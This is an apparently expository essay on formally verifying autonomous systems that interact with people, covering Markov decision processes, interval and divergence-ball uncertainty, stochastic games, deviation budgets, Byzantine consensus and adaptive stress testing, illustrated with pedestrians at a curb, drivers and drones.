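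Some dangerous behavior is hard to classify as either accidental error or attack. The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 deliberately disabled safety systems to complete a test, but they meant no harm. A slip rate of 0.001 for pressing the wrong button doesn't measure how often people will break a rule to finish a job, and a threat defined by weapons and explosives doesn't include operators like these.

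## How can one model contain both free choices and probabilities?

Nuclear regulators use probabilities to assess operators' mistakes and, in a separate analysis, a worst-case threat to assess sabotage. A Markov decision process can include both kinds of assumption in one model. Software can then calculate the highest failure probability that any pattern of free choices could produce.

### Working backward from failure

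A Markov decision process has a set of states and, for each state, a set of available actions. Each action has known probabilities of leading to each possible next state. A strategy is a rule for picking actions. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard definition, which lets the rule depend on everything that has happened so far. Fixing the strategy leaves a Markov chain, a model with only random steps, so it has a single failure probability.

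There are far too many strategies to try one by one, so a probabilistic model checker works backward from failure, much as the Hamilton-Jacobi method does. Let V(s, k) be the highest probability of failure within k steps, starting from state s. It is 1 in every failure state. In every other state V(s, 0) = 0, and

V(s, k) = max over actions a of [sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, k − 1)].

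This procedure is called value iteration. After k rounds, it gives the exact answer for a time limit of k steps. If the specification has no time limit, the values approach the answer from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Reliable tools therefore also calculate an upper bound.

Take the ten people at the curb again, and let one of them do as he likes while the other nine each step out with probability 0.001. Suppose they decide one after another and he goes last. If somebody has already stepped out, he can follow and cause a collision, so V = 1. If nobody has, he can't cause one alone, so V = 0. The worst-case collision probability is therefore the chance that at least one of the other nine steps out:

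1 − 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.0090.

The probability of a collision is about one in 110 passes, compared with one in 22,000 when all ten agents are random and certainty when all ten are free. This probability is the same if the free agent decides first, because he can step out and wait for one of the others to do so too.

Real models are much bigger. According to Feng and colleagues, PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, can handle up to 10¹⁰ states. Ten people who can each stand in any of 100 places have 10²⁰ joint positions. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) describes one way to shrink a model. It starts from a psychological model of a driver and reduces the combined state of driver and car from seven variables to five before checking, so the resulting proof covers the simplified driver.

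People also have memories, but the next step in a Markov model depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects behavior. Feng and colleagues, for example, represent fatigue by counting the tasks an operator has done. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses data from a user study to model how drivers change their preferred level of automation. It starts with a simple Markov chain and leaves open the use of more complex models. The simple chain is easier to check, but it treats a driver who has just been frightened like any other driver in the same state.

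### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

An engineer who can't defend the figure of 0.001 may still be able to defend a range. An interval Markov decision process gives each probability a lower and an upper limit and lets the adversary pick any values in between, as long as they add up to 1. If each of the ten people steps out with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.005, the adversary picks 0.005 for everyone:

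P(collision) = 1 − 0.995¹⁰ − 10 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³.

This is about 24 times the risk at 0.001, but still one-eighth of the risk with one completely free person. A fivefold error about everyone therefore raises the bound less than knowing nothing about one person.

The range also covers some dependence between people, because the adversary may raise one person's probability after somebody else has stepped out. But the adversary can't raise it above 0.005, so the model still doesn't cover a bus that makes everybody run at once.

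When a step has more than two possible outcomes, the adversary first gives each outcome its minimum probability. It then adds as much as it can to the worst outcome, moves on to the next worst, and continues until the total is 1. Here is the result for a driver in some state on a highway:

| Next state | Chance of failure from there | Allowed range | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the road | 1 | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.02 |
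| Drifting | 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| In lane | 0 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.93 |

The worst-case failure probability is 0.02 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.025.

Both dangerous outcomes have their maximum probabilities here, although it may be very unlikely that the data underestimate both by so much. A convex Markov decision process can exclude such combinations because it allows any convex set of distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of any two of its members. One example is a likelihood set, which contains the distributions that fit the recorded data almost as well as the best fit.

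In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (2013), Puggelli, Li and colleagues proved that a computer can find the worst case for both kinds of set in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. An earlier method for intervals listed every corner of each set as a separate action, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Puggelli and colleagues instead rewrote the adversary's maximization as an equivalent minimization, which turns the whole calculation into one convex optimization problem.

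The paper also shows that even a small range of possible probabilities can matter a lot. In one example, several computers flip coins to agree on a value, and a design setting controls how long they keep flipping. With perfectly fair coins, a higher setting improves the guaranteed probability of agreement on a particular value. If one computer's coin may be biased by just 1%, raising the setting soon lowers that guaranteed probability. An engineer who relied on the model with fair coins would choose the wrong setting. In another example, a device must find an unused network address before a deadline. Uncertainty about how often messages are lost raised the worst-case probability of missing the deadline up to tenfold. Both examples involve machines following a protocol, whereas nobody knows the probabilities of human behavior to within 1%.

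### Distracted drivers in a simulator

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to people. Volunteers drove four courses in a car simulator while a phone app sometimes prompted them to answer a call or send a text, and a camera recorded the positions of their arms. The researchers sorted over an hour of driving data into 150 situations by the road ahead and the driver's posture. For each situation, they used the steering recorded over the next 1.2 seconds to estimate the probabilities of staying in lane, changing lanes or leaving the road.

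They then linked these situations into a model of a longer maneuver, a right turn followed by a left turn, with and without an obstacle. For the three drivers they report on, they calculated the highest and lowest probability of leaving the road. Distraction and the obstacle both increased the danger. Treating the estimated probabilities as exact gave much lower risks than using ranges, and Sadigh and colleagues call these lower figures potentially too optimistic. They judged intervals too conservative and likelihood sets a good compromise.

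That last judgment is based only on comparing the three methods with one another. It was not checked against how often the drivers actually left the road on this maneuver, so a result in the middle could still be far too low.

Their intervals are also narrower than the data justify. At what they call a 95% confidence level, the interval runs from 5% below the estimate to 5% above it, regardless of the number of observations. Raising their confidence level narrows the interval, whereas it would widen a conventional confidence interval. If a driver left the road three times in 3,000 observations, their 95% interval would be 0.00095 to 0.00105, while a conventional one would run from about 0.0002 to 0.003.

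An hour of driving contains 3,000 separate stretches of 1.2 seconds, or an average of 20 for each of the 150 situations. If a driver never left the road in 20 stretches, the true probability could still be as high as one in seven. But the interval model would treat leaving the road as impossible, because 5% above zero is still zero.

### When the adversary can change the driver

Puggelli and colleagues rely on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary's choice of distribution in one state doesn't restrict its choice in any other. This makes sense for unrelated errors, but much less sense for a person, whose boldness at one moment is evidence of how bold she will be at the next.

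Suppose a driver approaches a roundabout and pulls out in front of a self-driving car with probability p. Once in the roundabout, she keeps going with the same probability p and otherwise stops in the car's path. A crash happens if she pulls out and then stops, which has probability p × (1 − p). If p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the crash probability is at most 0.25, reached at p = 0.5. A rectangular model lets the adversary choose p separately for each decision, so it can use 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The bound is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the driver no longer has to be equally bold in both decisions.

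The bound of 0.81 is still sound, since the larger set includes every driver with a single p. It is also easy to calculate, because each state's worst distribution depends only on the values of the next states, so value iteration can handle the states one at a time. With a shared p, the worst value in one state may be harmless in another, so the computer has to consider all the states together. The failure probability becomes a polynomial in p whose peak may lie anywhere in the range, as it does here. In a model with thousands of states and several shared parameters, that polynomial can be enormous.

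Puggelli and colleagues wanted to relax rectangularity to make the analysis less conservative. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2024) likewise note that describing the probabilities with parameters adds structure and avoids overly conservative models. Researchers are still studying how hard the resulting calculations are, for example in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026).

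One practical alternative is to sample many values of the shared parameters, such as p, and check the model that each produces. Badings (2025) develops sampling methods that need no assumptions about how the parameters are distributed. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 randomly drawn drivers all meet the specification, then with 95% confidence fewer than one driver in 1,000 from the same distribution would violate it. Sampling keeps each driver consistent from one state to the next, but it replaces a guarantee for every driver in the range with one for most drivers, and it requires a source of parameter values that resembles the real population.

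### Moving every probability by up to ε

Another approach starts with a Markov chain and measures how much damage small changes to its probabilities could do. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, let an attacker change each vulnerable probability by at most ε. (In Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, ε is instead the chance that the world model is wrong.) The attacker makes all the changes before the system starts and can't revise them later.

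Some of the attackers that Oakley and colleagues consider can change only the probabilities of steps that were already possible, while others can also add steps that were impossible. In one test, a robot had to cross a grid of 25 squares within 200 steps, and ε was 0.3. An attacker who controlled five squares and could add steps cut the robot's chance of success from over 95% to almost zero. An attacker who controlled three squares and couldn't add steps cut it only to 85%. Because the attackers also controlled different numbers of squares, these figures don't isolate the effect of adding steps, but Oakley and colleagues found that attacks that added steps were more effective in general. A driver model that leaves out wrong-way driving has the same weakness if somebody does drive the wrong way.

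Using the same ε for every probability makes little sense when some events are rare. With ε = 0.1, the chance that each of the ten people steps out could rise from 0.001 to 0.101, and the car would hit somebody in 27% of passes. An ε small enough to give a useful result for the pedestrians might be much too small for a driver's choice between two ordinary lanes.

Oakley and colleagues' search method also can't prove that a system is safe. It looks for the worst attack by improving one step at a time, and they note that the problem is not convex in general. The search can therefore stop at an attack that is worse than similar attacks but not the worst overall. Any damaging attack it finds is real, but failing to find one is weaker evidence of safety than the bounds from Puggelli and colleagues' method.

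### When the machine has choices too

A Markov decision process has a single strategy for all its free choices. If the car's actions and the pedestrians' actions are both free, neither the highest nor the lowest failure probability is the number an engineer wants, because the highest occurs when the car is trying to hit people and the lowest when the pedestrians are doing their best to help the car avoid them.

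A stochastic game solves this by giving each state to one of two players. The calculation takes the action with the lowest failure probability in the car's states and the action with the highest in the pedestrians' states. Random steps work as before. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, finds a strategy for the machine that meets the specification whatever the other player does.

Feng and colleagues used both kinds of model for a drone that photographs sites along a road network. A human operator steers the camera, tells the drone to circle again if a picture is bad, and at some sites chooses the next road. In the Markov decision process, each of the operator's choices has a fixed probability. The drone could then visit three sites in an expected time of about 400 time units, entering restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding those zones altogether took at least 1,040 time units.

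In the game, the operator could choose any road, and the expected time for the mission rose to about 3,500. On a mission to visit every site, a fully adversarial operator could send the drone around the same loop forever. Feng and colleagues call this unrealistic and add a delegation probability, the chance that the operator lets the drone choose the road. When this probability was 0.4 or higher, the worst-case expected time for the three-site mission was roughly 300 to 500.

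Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators and say their numbers are fictional, so their results show how strongly the answer depends on the assumptions, but not how well a real team would do. The delegation probability is still a clever choice because it is a single number that researchers could measure in training, and it doesn't depend on the map. A full behavioral model needs a probability for every road at every junction.

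They also suggest a way to improve a set of distributions gradually. The engineer starts with a set that allows everything and finds which extreme distribution limits the drone's performance. She then collects data to see whether operators ever behave like that, shrinks the set if they don't, and repeats. This way, she collects data where it affects the bound most. Rare acts still require large samples, so the method is better suited to habits, such as an operator's preferred roads, than to one-in-a-million mistakes.

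### An adversary who can see inside the machine

In a standard Markov decision process, the adversary sees the whole state and its history. The state may include things no real person could know, such as whether the car's pedestrian detector is working at that instant.

Imagine a car creeping along beside a pedestrian for ten seconds. It checks for her ten times a second, and each check independently fails with probability 0.001. She can step out once, at any of these 100 moments, and the car hits her only if the check at that moment fails. A real pedestrian doesn't know when a check fails, so her risk is 0.001 whichever moment she picks. The standard adversary waits for a failure and then steps out. The collision probability is then

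1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or 95 times higher. An engineer who takes this figure at face value may spend months improving a detector that was already good enough.

In this example, she could fix the model by having the pedestrian decide before each check. This works only because each failure is over in an instant. If a failure lasts half a second, the state has to record it, and the adversary can see it and have the pedestrian step out before it ends.

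The more general remedy is to specify what each person can observe and require her to act the same way in situations that look the same to her. This gives more realistic bounds, but value iteration no longer works, because it picks the worst action separately for each state. The person's worst action now depends on her whole history of observations. If she sees one of two signals at every step, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps, and a strategy needs an action for each. With no time limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every such model, whether an adversary with limited information can push the failure probability above a given threshold.

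The problem is worse with several people, because a single adversary who controls ten pedestrians can use what one of them sees to decide what another does, even if a truck blocks their view of each other. Ruling this out requires a separate strategy for each person, based only on what that person sees.

An engineer can always assume the standard adversary, who sees the full state, because a bound that holds against that adversary also holds against one who sees less. Assuming that the machine sees the full state is dangerous. If a game lets the car's strategy depend on the full state, the solver may produce a strategy that brakes exactly when a pedestrian has decided to run. The proof would be correct for the model, but the real car can't observe her decision. Feng and colleagues' model includes the operator's workload in the state, so a drone that followed the computed strategy might need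 to know how busy the operator was.

Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, faced this problem with a drone that receives false location data from an attacker. The drone can't tell from that data alone whether it is off course, so it can't follow a strategy that depends on its true position. The researchers describe this hidden information as a challenge for computing a strategy. In their system, a human operator checks the reported location from time to time, and they ran experiments with people to learn how operators do this.

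## What is gained by limiting how far others may deviate?

In the drone model, a fully adversarial operator could send the aircraft around the same loop forever, because nothing limited how often the operator made the worst choice. An uncertainty budget limits the number of deviations, or the total amount of deviation, that the adversary may make.

At the curb, a budget of one deviation means that at most one of the ten people steps out. The car can avoid any one person, so a collision becomes impossible and the worst-case bound falls from 1 to 0. But the proof doesn't cover a pass on which two people step out, so a claim about the real street has to include the chance of that:

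P(failure) ≤ P(budget exceeded) + worst-case P(failure) within the budget.

Here the last term is 0, so the whole risk lies in exceeding the budget. If each person steps out independently with probability 0.001, that happens with probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Now suppose two of the ten are friends who always cross together. Each still steps out with probability 0.001, but never without the other. Then

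P(budget exceeded) = 0.001 + 0.999 × P(two or more of the other eight step out) ≈ 0.001 + 0.00003 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻³.

The risk is 23 times higher, although each person steps out exactly as often as before. An engineer who records only how often individuals step out can't tell the two cases apart.

### Thirty late people out of a hundred

The best-known budget comes from robust optimization, which looks for decisions that still work when some of the numbers behind them are wrong. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed it in 2004. Suppose a hospital robot has to make a delivery within b seconds. Person j usually delays it by aⱼ seconds, but the delay may be up to dⱼ seconds longer or shorter. Let xⱼ be 1 if the robot's route passes person j and 0 if it doesn't. With a budget of Γ deviations, the route has to satisfy

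[sum of aⱼxⱼ] + [largest sum of dⱼxⱼ over any Γ people] ≤ b.

If the route passes 100 people and every dⱼ is 2 seconds, the worst case adds 200 seconds without a budget and 60 seconds with a budget of Γ = 30.

There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to pick 30 people out of 100, so a computer can't check them one by one. Bertsimas and Sim avoid this by putting a price q on each deviation. No group of Γ people can add more than Γ × q plus the amounts by which individual delays exceed q. This gives an ordinary linear constraint,

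[sum of aⱼxⱼ] + Γ × q + [sum of pⱼ] ≤ b, where pⱼ ≥ dⱼxⱼ − q, pⱼ ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0.

The solver chooses q and the pⱼ along with the route. With q = 2, every pⱼ can be 0 and the added delay is 30 × 2 = 60 seconds, which is the most the adversary could cause. Linear programming theory guarantees that some q always gives an exact match, so the simpler constraint is exactly as strict as the original.

If the deviations are independent and symmetric, meaning that a person is as likely to save the robot time as to cost it the same amount, the chance of missing the deadline is at most

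exp(−Γ²/2n),

where n is the number of people. For n = 100 and Γ = 30, this is exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011. The bound allows all 100 people to deviate. It holds because the long and short delays mostly cancel out. It is also cautious: if everyone is exactly 2 seconds early or late with equal probability, the true chance is about 0.0009.

The Γ needed for a given level of protection grows only with the square root of n. For the same 0.011, a crowd of 10,000 needs a budget of 300, or 3% of the people, while a group of ten needs 9.5, which is almost the full worst case. The method therefore suits large numbers of small effects. It helps little at the curb, where one person who stands well back can't cancel out another who steps into the road. It also fails if a fire alarm fills the corridor and delays the robot at every step.

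### Traitors and faulty servers

Computer scientists count deviating machines in much the same way. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals who communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan. Some are traitors, who may do anything, including telling different generals different things. With oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal, so coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

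Three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other lieutenant claims that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. With four generals, each lieutenant passes the order on to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions he receives. If the commander is loyal, at least two of those versions are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and make the same decision.

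Lamport and colleagues show that the problem can be solved for any number of traitors if the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge. Restricting what a traitor can do thus achieves more than restricting how many traitors there are. A railing along a curb would have a similar effect, since it stops everyone behind it from stepping into the street.

Databases and cloud services use protocols of this kind, which are usually guaranteed to work with up to f faulty machines. Like the design basis threat for nuclear plants, f sets what the system must withstand but doesn't estimate how often that limit will be exceeded. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, argue that no such system is completely reliable, because the number of faults can always exceed f. They calculated how likely one popular protocol, PBFT,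 is to be safe and live if each machine fails independently with probability 1%. "Safe" means the working machines never commit contradictory data, and "live" means they eventually process every request.

| Machines | Fault budget f | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 1 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 2 | 99.997% | 99.997% |

The systems with four and five machines have the same budget, but they behave differently when two faulty machines exceed it. The larger system may stop working but its data stay consistent, while the smaller one may commit contradictory data. The five-machine system is also safer than the seven-machine one, which has twice the budget. Two cars can likewise differ in ways their budgets don't show. Both may be proven safe when one pedestrian steps out, but if a second does too, one car may brake hard enough to hit her at walking pace while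 the other hits her at full speed.

Frank and colleagues assume independent failures in these figures but stress that real faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities. If a shared flaw had a 0.1% chance of disabling all seven machines, the chance of failure would rise from 0.003% to about 0.1%, and adding more machines with the same flaw would not lower it.

### Disturbances over time

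A budget can also limit how often disturbances occur during a single run. *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016) studies games in which a disturbance occasionally overrides the controller's move. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extends this work from safety to a much wider range of specifications. Each state has a resilience, the number of disturbances needed to make the controller fail, and a k-resilient controller succeeds despite up to k − 1 disturbances. The model includes no assumption about how frequent the disturbances are.

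Suppose a car can be in the center of its lane, at the edge or off the road. A gust pushes it one position outward, and the controller can then steer it one position back. At the edge, the resilience is 1 because one gust pushes the car off the road. In the center, it is 2 because that takes two gusts in a row. An optimally resilient controller uses a strategy that withstands the most disturbances possible from every state. According to Neider and colleagues, finding this strategy takes only polynomially more time than solving the game without disturbances.

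Their example is a girl, Alice, whose father keeps asking for water from a well. In a model without disturbances, she does equally well by going herself or by sending either of her brothers. But her father may get angry if she sends the older brother, which is tolerable as long as it doesn't go on forever, and the younger brother may drop the jug, which would be a disaster even once. Counting disturbances distinguishes these strategies without requiring an estimate of how likely the younger brother is to drop the jug.

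However, a budget that only counts deviations ignores the time between them. Two gusts an hour apart don't endanger the car, but they exceed a budget of one, and any car will meet more than one gust in its lifetime. For a machine that runs for years, the budget has to apply to a short period, such as one deviation every ten seconds, and the engineer has to prove that the machine recovers fully within that period.

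Most people also deviate slightly all the time. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (2020) separates normal disturbances, which may always occur, from rare high spikes, which count against the budget. A pedestrian could then drift 20 cm sideways at any moment without using any of the budget, but a lunge would count against it.

Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, limit the size of disturbances instead of their number. They look for the controller that withstands the largest disturbance while still completing its task, and examine how much extra control effort this takes. If the car stays safe as long as nobody strays more than 0.8 m from the expected path, for example, an engineer can measure how often people stray further. For nonlinear systems the method relies on scenario optimization,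 so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

### When the budget runs out

Interval models let the adversary use extreme probabilities at every step. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, allow it to depart from the usual probabilities at most D times. They add the number of remaining deviations, d, to the state, so that a computer can still work backward. In terms of failure probability, with k steps left,

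V(s, k, d) = min over the car's actions of the larger of:

- the average of V(s′, k − 1, d) under the usual probabilities
- the highest average of V(s′, k − 1, d − 1) under any allowed probabilities.

When d = 0, only the usual probabilities remain. The number of states grows by a factor of D + 1, which is manageable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, still calls this model popular.

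The driver at the roundabout goes ahead with probability p, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If her usual p is 0.5, the highest crash probability is 0.25 with no deviations, 0.45 with one and 0.81 with two. Limiting deviations removes some of the pessimism, but bold drivers tend to stay bold, so it may make more sense to limit the number of unusual people than the number of unusual moments.

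Mannor and colleagues justify the choice of D with a probability bound. If each of T steps deviates independently with probability α, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is at most

Tα + (L/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18Tα/L)), where L = ln(1/δ).

For 1,000 steps with α = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a budget of 12, while an exact calculation gives 9. For the ten people at the curb and δ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 6 and the exact answer is 1. The engineer should therefore do the exact calculation for small groups. Both calculations assume independence, so neither is valid if the group includes a pair of friends.

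The strategy this method produces can also be dangerous. After one person has stepped out, a car with a budget of one may drive as though the other nine will stay where they are, just when somebody is most likely to follow. Mannor and colleagues have in mind events such as storms and market crashes, where it may be reasonable to assume that a second one is unlikely. When the other agents are people, the engineer can make the car always act as if the whole budget were left, and then verify that fixed strategy against the limited adversary.

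### Charging for improbable acts

A simple count gives a half step off the curb the same weight as a sprint across the road. Another kind of budget weights each act by how unlikely it is. An act with probability p uses −ln p nats of the budget. The probabilities of independent acts multiply, so the amounts they use add up. Stepping out with probability 0.001 uses 6.9 nats, so a budget of 10 allows one person to step out but not two, which would take 13.8. Outside a busy station, where the probability might be 0.01, each step uses only 4.6 nats. The same budget then allows two people to step out, and the proof correctly fails.

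The measured deviation reflects dependence between agents only if the model does. If the model includes the dependence between the two friends, their joint step counts as a deviation of 6.9 nats, which is within the limit. Treating them as independent raises the figure to 13.8 nats, so the step is excluded.

Common choices also use up the budget. A pedestrian who turns left or right with equal probability uses 0.69 nats each time, so fifteen such turns would exhaust a budget of 10 nats without anything unusual happening. An engineer can avoid this by counting only the difference in nats between the chosen action and the most likely one.

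A more serious problem is that many unlikely patterns can add up to a likely event. A budget of 10 excludes every pattern with a probability below e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. (This matches the collision risk at the curb only by coincidence.) If 1,000 people line the road instead of ten, the probability that any particular pair steps out is still far below that threshold. But there are about 500,000 pairs, and two or more people would step out on 26% of passes, all of which the budget would exclude.

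### Searching for the likeliest failure

Instead of fixing a budget in advance, an engineer can look for the cheapest way to make the system fail. This is the idea behind adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They point out that a search for any failure at all almost always succeeds, since an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment. Finding the likeliest failure is more informative. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the task as

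maximize P(path) over all paths that end in a failure.

This is the same as minimizing the total negative log-probability in nats. The search treats the simulator as a black box and uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters between two or three planes. They also searched for encounters in which the prototype failed but the older system it was meant to replace did not fail, and they reported the results to the developers.

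In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tried the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph, with one or two pedestrians. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. It produced collisions that happened because the driving software ignored anyone who was not yet in the road.

The ranking of failures is only as good as the probabilities assigned to deviations. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, with bell-curve variation around it, and chose the amount of variation themselves. A different assumption might have made another collision the most likely. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, add that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding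 the same type. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider variety of failures.

A failure that requires a deviation of 13.8 nats proves that the system is unsafe under any limit of 13.8 nats or more. But as with Oakley and colleagues' search for attacks, failing to find one that requires less deviation doesn't prove that the system is safe under a limit of 10 nats.

### Limiting the error in the whole distribution

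A budget can also limit how far the true distribution lies from the fitted one. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler distance,

D(Q, P) = sum over outcomes x of Q(x) × ln(Q(x)/P(x)),

where P is the fitted distribution and Q the true one. It is 0 when they agree. The engineer then proves the specification for every Q within a distance r of P, a set known as a divergence ball.

Suppose a failure has probability p under the fitted model. The highest probability that any distribution in the ball can give it depends only on p and r, as Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*. The adversary does best by raising the probability of every failing outcome by the same factor and lowering all the others by another common factor. This leaves only two cases, failure and no failure. The worst-case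 probability q is the solution above p of an equation that *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) also uses:

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r.

For the ten people, p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. With r = 0.01, trying q = 0.0031 gives

0.0031 × ln(0.0031/0.000045) ≈ 0.0031 × 4.23 ≈ 0.0131

0.9969 × ln(0.9969/0.999955) ≈ −0.0031,

which add up to 0.0100. The collision probability could therefore be as high as 3.1 × 10⁻³, nearly 70 times the fitted value.

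That increase is not pure pessimism. The distribution in which two friends always cross together lies at a distance of

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999²) ≈ 0.0079

from the one in which everybody acts independently. It is inside the ball, so the bound covers the friends even if the engineer never thought of them. The simple budget of one deviation offers no such protection.

The result depends heavily on how the engineer measures distance, as *What's in a ball?* (2015) warns. The chi-squared distance penalizes large increases in rare outcomes more severely. Here are the worst cases for both measures at a radius of 0.01, using the scaling of Aigner-Horev and colleagues:

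| Fitted probability | Worst case, Kullback-Leibler | Worst case, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| 0.001 | 0.0082 | 0.0055 |
| 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0031 | 0.0010 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00096 | 0.000014 |

For common events the choice hardly matters, but for an event with a fitted probability of 10⁻⁸ the two answers differ by a factor of almost 70.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) cites a result by Hu and Hong that proving a safety threshold δ for every model in a Kullback-Leibler ball is equivalent to proving a stricter threshold for the fitted model alone. With a radius of r = 0.01, a δ of 0.01 requires a fitted probability of at most 0.0016, a δ of 0.001 requires 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and a δ of 0.0001 requires about 10⁻⁴⁸. A ball of this size therefore can't be used to prove the small thresholds that road safety requires, however good the car is.

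A smaller radius requires more data. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives two standard ways to choose a ball that contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. For a yes-or-no choice and 95% confidence, a large-sample approximation justifies a radius of 0.01 after 192 observations, while a bound that holds for every sample size needs about 1,800. For the 1,024 possible patterns at the curb, even the approximation needs about 55,000 passes, and it is unreliable when most patterns never occur in the data. A smaller ball can sometimes be enough, because guaranteeing one expected cost doesn't require covering the whole distribution. But keeping a fitted probability of 10⁻⁹ from rising above 10⁻⁸ requires a radius of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, and by the same approximation that takes about 140 million observations. The 3/n rule gives a number of the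 same order of magnitude.

When the fitted model assigns zero probability to an act, such as wrong-way driving, every distribution in the ball does too, so increasing the radius does not help.

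## Can a behavioral model decide which actions to guard against?

A behavioral model can be badly wrong about how rare an action is and still separate plausible actions from implausible ones. An engineer can therefore use it to choose a bounded-rationality set, which contains the actions the model rates as good enough or likely enough. The verifier lets the adversary pick any action in this set and ignores all others.

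### Where to draw the line

One kind of set contains every action within a utility gap of ε from the best action. The other contains every action whose modeled probability reaches a cutoff. For the pedestrian who values waiting at 0 and stepping out at −3, the first kind of set includes stepping out if ε = 4 but not if ε = 2. With a cutoff of 0.01, the second kind includes stepping out at λ = 1, where its probability is 0.047, but not at λ = 2, where its probability is 0.0025.

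For actions inside the set, the proof doesn't depend on exact probabilities. It is the same whether a pedestrian steps out 5% or 50% of the time, and an error in the model matters only if it moves an action into or out of the set. But as with an uncertainty budget, any claim about the real street must also include the chance that somebody acts outside the set, which can be large if many rare actions are left out.

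A fixed cutoff can also fail when the model divides actions finely. If it lists 360 walking directions and λ is 0, each direction has a probability of 1/360. A cutoff of 0.01 then excludes all of them, although the model gives no reason to rule out any direction. To avoid this, the engineer can set the cutoff below one divided by the number of actions or define it relative to the probability of the most likely action. In a quantal response model, an action with utility ε below the best is exp(−λε) times as likely as the best action, so for any given λ, a relative cutoff keeps the same actions as a limit on how far utility can fall below the best.

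A set with a relative cutoff grows as λ falls, while a set with a fixed ε stays the same. The relative cutoff therefore suits a robot that revises λ while it watches a person. The fixed ε suits COBRA, a method for planning patrols against attackers who may choose any nearly optimal target.

### Learning λ from one person's walk

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat λ as a measure of how well the model fits the person in view. Somebody who walks around a coffee spill looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill. The robot therefore keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each of about ten values of λ, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every movement:

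new belief in λ = old belief in λ × P(action | λ) / [sum of the same product over all values of λ].

Suppose a woman is walking toward a door. At each step she can continue (utility 0) or veer off (utility −3), and the robot considers only two values of λ. If λ = 2, she veers with probability 0.0025. If λ = 0, she veers with probability 0.5. The robot's belief in λ = 0 is 1%, so it predicts that she will veer with probability

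0.99 × 0.0025 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0074.

Then she veers. The new belief in λ = 0 is

0.01 × 0.5 / 0.0074 ≈ 0.67,

and the predicted probability that she veers again is

0.33 × 0.0025 + 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.34.

One odd step raises the prediction from under 1% to 34%. Each ordinary step afterward roughly halves the odds that λ is 0, so after eight of them the prediction falls back below 1%.

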